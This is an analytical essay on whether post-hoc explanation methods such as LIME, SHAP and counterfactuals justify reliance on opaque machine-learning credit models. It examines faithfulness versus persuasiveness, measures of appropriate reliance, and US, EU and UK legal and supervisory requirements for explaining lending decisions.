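# Can after-the-fact explanations justify trust in AI decisions in financial services?

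## Credit models, explanations made afterwards, and the argument for relying on them

A credit model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to fall behind on repayments. Banks, card companies and online lenders use these models to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. For a long time, most credit models were simple enough for a person to check by hand. Many lenders now use machine learning, in which a program works out the formula from records of past loans, and the formula is often too complex for anyone to follow. According to *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a report by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new financial technology, machine-learning models were by then effectively deciding tens of thousands of consumer and small-business applications every week.

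Lenders commonly attach post-hoc explanations to these models. A separate method produces these accounts of a model's output after the fact, without changing the model. An explanation might be a note telling an applicant that her card balances counted against her, or a bar chart showing a loan officer which inputs moved the score. Many institutions and regulators hold that such explanations make it acceptable to rely on a model whose workings nobody can follow. That argument has several premises, and all of them must be true for a lender to rely on it.

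### From an application to a decision

Suppose someone applies for a £10,000 loan. The lender converts the application and credit file into a row of numbers: income, existing debts, the share of card limits in use, the months since the last missed payment, and perhaps several hundred more. From these, the model estimates the probability of default, which the lender compares with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 10%, an applicant at 7% gets the loan and an applicant at 12% does not. The lender chooses the cutoff as a business decision about how many bad loans it will accept in order to make good ones. It may also pass cases near the cutoff to a loan officer, who can follow the model or override it.

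A points scorecard shows how much each factor changes an applicant's score. It might start every applicant at 500 points, take off 60 for a missed payment in the past year, take off 35 for using more than 80% of card limits and add 40 for ten years with the same bank. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for building scorecards, works similarly. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, sums the results and converts the total into a probability. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a study of credit scoring under EU law, Górski (2026) treats such models as understandable in themselves, given some expertise. They are interpretable models, meaning that a person can follow the model's own calculation.

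Boosted trees are harder to interpret. A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions (is income above £28,000? was there a missed payment this year?) and ends in a number, and a single tree is as readable as a scorecard. Boosting adds hundreds of trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the prediction is the sum of all their numbers. Income might matter in the twelfth tree only for people with a recent missed payment, and in the three-hundredth only for people with little debt, so no single figure describes its effect. The same is true of a neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of weighted sums and applies a non-linear function to each sum. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that when thousands of parameters interact like this, nobody can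 conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs. They also cite an estimate from research on cognitive load that people can follow about seven rules at once.

A lender that builds its own model can inspect every tree and weight, but the model is still hard to understand because it has so many parts and they interact. Even a simple type of model can be too large to follow, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that this happens when a linear model has hundreds or thousands of significant inputs.

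Lenders accept opaque models because they expect better predictions. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), financial institutions report that their most accurate models are typically their least transparent, and that supervisors, boards and internal risk teams press for explanations as a result. Another argument for these models is wider access to credit. FinRegLab estimated that more than 50 million US adults have too little credit history for the most widely used scores, and argued that models using more varied data could reach some of them.

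### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains one decision by approximating how the model treats similar applicants. It makes many copies of the applicant's data with small changes, such as a slightly higher income or one fewer credit card, and runs each copy through the lender's model. Then it fits a short linear formula to the model's estimates, counting the copies that most resemble the real applicant more heavily, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) presents the result as a bar chart for each applicant, with green bars for inputs that push the prediction towards one outcome and red bars for inputs that push it the other way.

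Ribeiro and colleagues designed the method to balance how closely the short formula matches the model's outputs near the applicant against how complicated the formula is. Someone has to choose how many inputs to show and how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from the real case. The researchers acknowledged that if the model's outputs curve sharply even close to the applicant, there may be no straight-line formula that describes the model faithfully. They suggested measuring the misfit and showing that figure to the user with the explanation.

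SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction for one person and its average prediction among the inputs. Suppose a lender's model gives its applicants an average default probability of 9% and gives one applicant 15%. SHAP might divide the six-point difference into plus five for heavy card use, plus three for a missed payment, and minus two for a good income. To calculate these shares, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, imagine starting with no information about the applicant, revealing the inputs one at a time, and recording how much each one changes the prediction. The size of each change depends on the order, since a missed payment may matter less once the card balances are known, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, using the Shapley value from game theory. Because the model requires a value for every input, SHAP handles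 the unrevealed inputs by averaging the model's predictions over the values other people have. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, even though income and debt are related.

Both methods are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit or blame. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. To produce such a statement, a program searches through altered versions of the application for one that would be approved and differs as little as possible from the original. Someone must decide how to measure that difference, including whether £5,000 of income is a bigger change than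 closing two credit cards. There are usually several answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that giving the applicant a few varied ones may be more helpful than giving only the closest.

Some counterfactuals are true but don't give the applicant anything to act on. Górski imagines a 55-year-old applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't change their age, though the explanation might be very useful in a discrimination claim. Researchers use the term "actionable recourse" for counterfactuals limited to changes a person can make, such as cancelling credit cards.

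In their general forms, all three methods run the model on altered inputs and record the outputs, so a lender can apply them to almost any model, including one from an outside vendor. Most people need the attribution scores put into words before they can use them, and lenders can now use language models for this. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested this on credit risk predictions. It supports using language models to describe an attribution ranking that someone can audit, but not to replace the attribution method. Errors can then enter at two steps, the attribution and the description.

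### Four audiences

*Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the investment profession's main qualifying body, treats "Explainable to whom?" as the subject's central question. It distinguishes six groups of users. For lending, four audiences matter most.

A rejected applicant wants to know why she was turned down. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change before applying again. A loan officer has to decide, usually within minutes, whether to go along with the model on a particular application. A model validator, who works inside the bank but apart from the team that built the model, tests whether it is sound enough to use. This is part of model risk management, a bank's procedures for testing, approving and monitoring its models. The supervisor, the public authority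 that checks the bank, needs enough evidence to hold the bank responsible for what the model does.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues separate local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which describe a model's general behaviour. Individual customers mostly need local explanations, while validators and supervisors mostly need global ones. A bank that gives them all the same SHAP chart answers at most one of their questions. People also rely on the model in different ways. The officer follows its recommendation, the validator approves it for use, and the supervisor lets the approval stand. An applicant relies on it when she accepts the refusal, or spends a year paying down her cards because the letter mentioned card balances.

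### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computed. It can persuade people to accept the output even if it is not faithful. Suppose a model turns down an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the explanation names her short credit history. The loan officer has seen many refusals for short histories, so the explanation sounds sensible, which makes the officer less likely to ask whether her postcode affected the decision.

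Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. Other writers prefer the word "plausible" for the second quality. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as the power to convince, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Persuasiveness is not bad in itself, since applicants can't use an explanation they don't understand. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a program's forecast of reoffending along with a convincing account of how the program reached it,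 and believes the account. A loan officer is in much the same position.

Explanations usually diverge from the model because they are simplified. Herman describes fitting a decision tree forty levels deep to mimic a complex model, then cutting everything below the tenth level so that a person can read it. The shorter tree describes the model less accurately. Testing explanations on users can reduce accuracy further, because people prefer explanations that match what they already believe. A loan officer who is wrong about what makes a borrower risky will rate an explanation as clear if it agrees with the mistake.

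Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that using a second, simpler model to explain the original creates a dilemma. If the simpler model really matched the original, the original would have been readable all along and nobody would need the explanation. If it does not match, it is unfaithful, or at least nobody knows how faithful it is. This is too strong as a general verdict. A counterfactual can be exactly right about one applicant even though it leaves out nearly everything else the model does, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it by changing the income and running the application again. Jacovi and Goldberg take the more workable view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation of a complex model is an approximation, so the question is whether it is accurate enough, for this model and this kind of case, to support its intended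 use. Still, the dilemma rightly puts the burden on the lender to measure how faithful its explanations are, rather than infer it from how reasonable they sound.

A lender also can't infer from better decisions that an explanation accurately describes how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-reading system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation misrepresented how the system worked.

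### Trust, reliance and one hundred loans

Trust is an attitude, and is easily confused with reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers measure trust by asking people how far they believe in a system, and reliance by counting how often people follow its output. In an experiment for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice. Participants could also consult the AI's explanations or the evidence behind them. Those who used the explanations more tended to trust the system more, while those who used the evidence more tended to trust it less.

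Someone can also rely on a system without trusting it if their job requires them to use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI help. They add that knowing how much people rely on a system does not show whether they should. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

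An invented example shows why the distinction matters. An AI recommends approving or refusing each of 100 loans, and 80 of its recommendations are right. A loan officer makes the final decisions, first without explanations and then with them on an identical set of loans. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
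|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the AI when it is right (80 loans) | 76 | 79 |
| Officer follows the AI when it is wrong (20 loans) | 14 | 19 |
| Officer and AI agree | 90 | 98 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer agrees with the AI on 98 loans instead of 90, but makes worse decisions overall. The explanations stop the officer from wrongly overruling the AI on three loans, but also lead the officer to accept five AI mistakes that the officer would otherwise have caught. The officer now gets 80 loans right, the same number as the AI alone, and so no longer improves on its accuracy. A bank that tracked only how often its staff accepted the AI's recommendations would still call the explanations a success, and a survey might well find that the officer trusted the system more.

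Without explanations, the officer followed correct recommendations 95% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time. With explanations, those rates rose to about 99% and 95%. The difference between the two rates measures how well the officer could tell good advice from bad, and the explanations reduced it from 25 percentage points to less than four.

The total number of correct decisions can hide this. If the officer's habits stay as they are in the table but the AI becomes more accurate, explanations start to increase the number of correct decisions once the AI is right on about 87 loans in 100. This is because there are fewer bad recommendations to accept, not because the officer is better at spotting them. A trial that reports only higher accuracy, or only higher agreement, therefore omits the most important result, which is whether the officer catches the AI's mistakes. Results have to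 be split by whether the AI was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that separated right advice from wrong. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. According to the paper, the gain should not be read as a sign that explanations helped anyone tell correct advice from incorrect. The harm here is much milder than in the invented example, and there may be none, but the benefit that explanations should deliver is also missing.

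A stricter measure of reliance counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. If a loan officer would have approved a loan anyway, their agreement with the AI is not evidence of reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe this newer approach, now about as common in their sample as the simple count, in which people first decide alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their minds. Real lending adds a difficulty that laboratory studies avoid. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but almost never whether the people it refused would have, so some of the AI's mistakes go undetected.

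### The argument in four premises

The people who invented these methods argued for relying on them from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that explanations help people to trust and use machine learning effectively, provided that they are "faithful and intelligible". Lundberg and Lee wrote that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". Later work can omit these conditions. In 2025, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* described explainable AI as techniques that allow people to comprehend and trust a model's results, a definition that assumes explanations justify trust.

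Many organisations in finance make this argument. CFA Institute links explanations to regulatory compliance and institutional trust, but warns that people may over-rely on them. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that insurers could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising the tools' limits. Vendors are less cautious. In *A Quick Guide to Model Explainability*, Experian, which sells help with building machine-learning models, promises that machine learning on blended data will deliver a lift of around 60 to 70 percent over traditional scorecards "while maintaining explainability".

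Post-hoc methods appeal to banks because they leave the model unchanged, so a bank keeps the model's accuracy and has nothing to rebuild. It can also use the same tool on next year's model. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the outcome without describing how the model works, so the bank can explain a refusal without revealing its formula. Wachter and colleagues set out to offer this advantage. FinRegLab noted in 2021 that new tools for explaining and managing complex models had made machine learning in credit more realistic for firms than it had been just a few years earlier.

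Stated in full, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. The explanation is faithful to what the model computed.
2. The person who receives it understands it.
3. Understanding it lets that person tell good outputs from bad.
4. The person acts on the difference.

If all four hold, a bank has good reason to expect appropriate reliance. If one fails, decisions may still improve, as they would for the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, but not because the explanation is true.

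The argument assumes that someone who understands a model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. This step gets the least attention and may be the weakest. A faithful explanation describes the model, but whether the recommendation is right depends on the borrower. Suppose the explanation correctly reports that heavy card use drove a refusal. The officer still can't tell whether the applicant would have repaid without knowing something the model does not, such as that the balance was a one-off hospital bill she has since cleared. The apparent meaning of an input can also mislead. Afroogh and colleagues point out that LIME may flag age in a default model even when age does not predict default, because the model uses age only to correct other inputs that do.

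Sometimes, though, an explanation does help people judge whether to rely on a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheism group. This was an obviously bad reason, and the accuracy figure had hidden it. But the fault lay in the model as a whole, and a validator with enough time might catch a fault of that kind. A loan officer more often sees a plausible reason that is wrong about one applicant, and can't tell this from the reason itself.

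Acting on the difference depends on circumstances that explanation methods cannot change. The officer may need a manager's signature to override the model, or may know that only overrides attract questions. The applicant may understand exactly what she would have to change but be unable to change it. A bank can check whether an explanation is faithful by running its own model again. The other three premises are about people, and the only way to check them is to watch what people do when the model is wrong.

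## What the law and bank supervisors ask of an explanation

An explanation of a credit decision has to satisfy two bodies of rules. Credit and data-protection law entitles a rejected applicant to some account of the lender's reasons. Supervisory guidance covers how well the bank's own staff should understand a model before they use it. The rules differ on whether the explanation must accurately reflect the model, whether the reader must be able to understand it, and whether she can use it to contest the decision. Few of them treat an explanation as a reason to rely on the model, which the four-premise argument requires.

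### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the rule that fills in its details. A lender that refuses a completed application must send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice must either give the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The law firm Venable (2023) notes that the duty also covers existing customers, for instance when a lender closes one person's account or worsens its terms.

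The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), another law firm's summary, lists statements that fail this test, such as telling the applicant that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

The official commentary on Regulation B comes close to defining a faithful explanation. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors in that system, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. In one of the commentary's examples, a lender that refuses a loan because of the age of the car must give that reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with her creditworthiness. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted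 against her. It can cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

American law puts accuracy ahead of clarity, so a lender's notice can be true but baffling. The law also gives the applicant little help in challenging the decision. The reasons in the notice may help her spot a mistake in her file or lead her to suspect discrimination, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives her no right to have the decision reviewed.

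Accuracy also leaves the lender some choice, even on a scorecard that anyone can read. The commentary accepts two ways of picking the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among applicants who only just passed. These invented figures show how the answers can differ:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
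|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 52 |
| Years with the bank | 10 | 20 | 18 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on card use (by 25 points, versus 20 for missed payments). Compared with those who just passed, she falls furthest short on missed payments (by 22 points, versus 15 for card use). Both answers are lawful and describe the scorecard correctly. A real notice would probably list both factors, since the commentary treats up to four reasons as useful. But a scorecard with thirty factors has far more possible reasons than a notice would list, so the choice of comparison can determine which ones the applicant is given.

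For a points scorecard, the comparison with all applicants gives the same figures as SHAP when the lender uses all applicants as its reference group. Boosted trees have no fixed points to compare, so SHAP or a similar method has to produce the figures first. Regulators wrote the commentary with scorecards in mind, and it contains no test for checking those figures.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

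The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, tried to close that gap in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that because post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, the lender must be able to validate how accurate the approximation is, and warned that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. On this reading, the lender has to establish the first premise, faithfulness, before it uses the model on anyone.

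The following year, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how lenders use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. Many lenders tick the nearest reason, but the circular allows this only if that reason is specific and was a principal reason for the decision. In one of the circular's examples, which the law firm BH Law PLLC repeats, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague if the model refused someone because of her profession. That reason sounds sensible and may even be true of her, but it conceals what the model used. It is close to the unfaithful but persuasive explanation that worried Jacovi and Goldberg.

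The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It gave general reasons and found no particular fault with either circular. It said that it now wanted guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. The CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm last updated on 2 April 2026, still lists both as withdrawn.

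The withdrawal had a limited legal effect because the circulars interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, which remain in force. In an April factsheet, FinRegLab (2026) still tells lenders that notices must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and describes validating an explanation technique in the setting where the lender will use it. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and advises on using them in court (NCLC, 2025). Judges need not follow these documents but can still find their reasoning persuasive.

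Enforcement has changed more, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise action against lenders who depart from the withdrawn guidance. The warning about post-hoc explanations also no longer has official standing. A careful lender should still reach the same conclusion, since it cannot know that its notice is accurate unless it can check whether card use was a principal reason. But a less careful lender can run SHAP and report the top four inputs without checking them, unless someone objects.

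Consumer groups want Congress to require more. In August 2026 comments to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, NCLC (2026) asked for a law giving applicants notice that an AI model was involved, the specific reasons for the outcome and a right to dispute it. The right to dispute would be the largest change, and European applicants already have a version of it.

### European law and the right to contest

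The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Under Article 22, a lender may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 separately entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

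For years credit bureaus argued that these rules did not apply to them, because they only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA then declined to disclose how it had weighted her data, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, because only the bureau knew how the score was produced, and the bureau would owe her nothing.

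A bank offers an explanation to justify relying on a model, but under the SCHUFA ruling, heavy reliance triggers stricter rules that an explanation alone does not satisfy. A lender that relies heavily on a model without meeting one of the three grounds in Article 22 is breaking the law, even if its explanations are perfect.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and full enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would be enough.

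The Court thus required an explanation to be faithful, intelligible and useful for challenging the decision. It suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, eight years earlier. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected material to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

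Borrowers have had a more direct right to an explanation since 20 November 2026. Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 apart from mortgages, applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the outcome.

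Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so for ordinary consumer loans it will mostly fill gaps. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk chapter, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. Article 86 is outside that chapter and the proposal did not change its date, but the right may have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

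The high-risk chapter also contains a rule on reliance, which is unusual for legislation. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article mentions explanation tools as an aid to interpretation, but using them does not excuse the overseer from deciding whether the output is right.

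The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if the company informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it. The UK also has no close equivalent of the American notice. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit bureau's information must tell her so and name the bureau, but the statute does not require it to list its principal reasons.

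| | What triggers the duty | Must the explanation match the model? | Must the applicant be able to follow it? | Does it come with a right to contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Refusal or worse terms, however decided | Yes | Specific, but may be puzzling | No |
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Solely automated decision, including a score the lender draws strongly on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
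| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Assessment that involves automated processing | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system | Not expressly | Yes | No |

The two newest texts explicitly require explanations to be clear but not accurate, so a lender could comply with their wording by giving a clear explanation that does not match its model. A court might well read an accuracy requirement into both, because an applicant who is given a false explanation cannot contest the real reasons for the decision.

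### Objections to explanation rights

Some critics doubt that post-hoc methods can supply what these laws require. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined several areas of European law and concluded that each requires different properties of an explanation. They found that existing methods do not fully provide these properties, and fall short mainly in correctness and in showing how much confidence an explanation deserves.

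Another difficulty is that the giver and the receiver of an explanation may want different things. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work by Bordt and others, who call these situations adversarial contexts. A refused applicant wants grounds for a challenge, and the lender would prefer that she had none. Post-hoc methods are ambiguous, so whoever runs them can steer the result. If two methods give different but defensible reasons, the lender can choose between them, and the applicant never learns that there was another answer. Lenders have a milder form of this discretion when they choose the comparison group under Regulation B, but the applicant's lawyer could at least check that by hand.

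Counterfactuals avoid part of the problem because each one is either true or false of the model, but the lender still chooses which true one to report. In Górski's example, the bank would have approved a 55-year-old applicant had he been 50. If the bank preferred not to mention age, it could probably find a different true statement, perhaps that a higher income would also have been enough. That explanation would be clear, correct and something he could act on, but it would hide the fact he most needed for a discrimination claim. An explanation that helps someone reapply does not necessarily help him contest the decision, although the law tends to treat a single document as serving both purposes.

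Even an honest and complete explanation covers only one person's case. Discrimination usually shows up in how a lender treats whole groups, which no applicant can see from her own letter. The bank and its supervisor have to look for it by examining the model across thousands of cases.

### What American supervisors asked for, and what replaced it

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the main US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces it to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks relied on complex models that produced wrong results with high confidence and that too few people had independently challenged.

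SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to find a model's limits and senior enough to get it changed. To validate a model, reviewers checked whether its design and theory made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. The guidance set no explicit standard of explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find the idea implied in its demands. A bank had to document the model's theory, logic and limitations, and the staff using it had to be able to question its assumptions when the outputs looked wrong.

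Understanding a model was therefore only part of the case for using it. A model that everyone in the bank understood could still fail when reviewers compared its forecasts with actual defaults. SR 11-7 also allowed for incomplete understanding. If an outside vendor would not reveal how its model worked, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

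The OCC was more explicit in a 2021 handbook for its examiners, who inspect banks. It defined explainability as how far bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions and the process behind them. For models hard to evaluate, it expected a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the particular use. This was probably the clearest US supervisory statement on explainability.

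On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance. The new version, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, tells banks to match their model risk management to their size and how much they use models. The OCC (2026) described it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its counterpart to SR 11-7, the 2021 handbook and a 1997 examination guide on credit scoring models. The replacement sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC stated that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was guidance too, but American Banker points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that it was in effect a rule.

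The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies called both novel and rapidly evolving, and promised to issue a request for information. If a lender calculates SHAP values for a boosted-tree credit model and has a language model turn them into a letter to the applicant, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. American Banker accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests such systems, and that each bank will have to work out its own answer.

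### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

The OCC issued a framework for AI in Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order from that autumn. The OCC (2026) defines the term as the technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so an ordinary credit model would count. However, the OCC refers models that are neither generative nor agentic back to the April guidance in a footnote, so the framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance left out.

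The central idea of the OCC's framework is that controls should be stricter where failure would have worse consequences. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-following program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Opacity matters less in this framework than in the 2021 handbook. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of many factors in rating a use, alongside reversibility, customer impact and the sensitivity of the data. The framework also states that a bank's legal obligations stay the same even when complexity and opacity make an outcome harder to explain.

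The guidance is for examiners and places no duties on banks. It may still affect banks, since they typically follow such guidance closely, according to the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month because the OCC had not dealt with the risk of AI models turning down creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes Evan LeFlore, Better Markets' director of AI policy, asking how a bank that can't explain a refusal can "claim its processes are credible". His colleague Phillip Basil added that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent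 about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

Basil's point about the inconsistency has merit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says banks need not define a separate appetite for its risks. Yet according to Morrison Foerster, the governance section suggests that a bank's board may set one. That section mentions boards and senior managers only in terms of what they "may" do.

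LeFlore's complaint is weaker as a legal argument, because ECOA already requires every lender to give reasons and the OCC cannot remove that duty. It also uses the argument for relying on explanations in reverse, treating the ability to explain a refusal as the test of a credible process. A bank's inability to explain a refusal is a bad sign, but an explanation proves much less, because a bank can give an accurate reason for refusing someone who would have repaid. Better Markets seems to recognize this, since a report it published shortly before also called for independent audits of lending models, which could catch such mistakes when a letter to the applicant could not.

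### Trading explainability for performance

Other supervisors still emphasise understanding. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk treat a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex and so in need of closer control. The regulator also expects banks to tell a model's users about its merits and limitations. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), went further in its 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, under which validators were to make sure that the relevant people could understand the model. The final guideline, published in September 2025, covers insurers as well as banks and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

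Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that such demands, if applied strictly, may rule out useful models. They write for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports supervisors around the world, though the views are their own. They find it ironic that under existing rules, a model nobody can explain gets a high risk rating, which then brings closer scrutiny of whether anyone can explain it. They also cite Dutch regulators' concern about the models banks use to work out how much capital to hold against losses. The rules require the results to be "plausible and intuitive", whereas a machine-learning model may give estimates that are better but unintuitive. This requirement favours models that match what bankers already believe, and explanations can be persuasive but wrong for the same reason.

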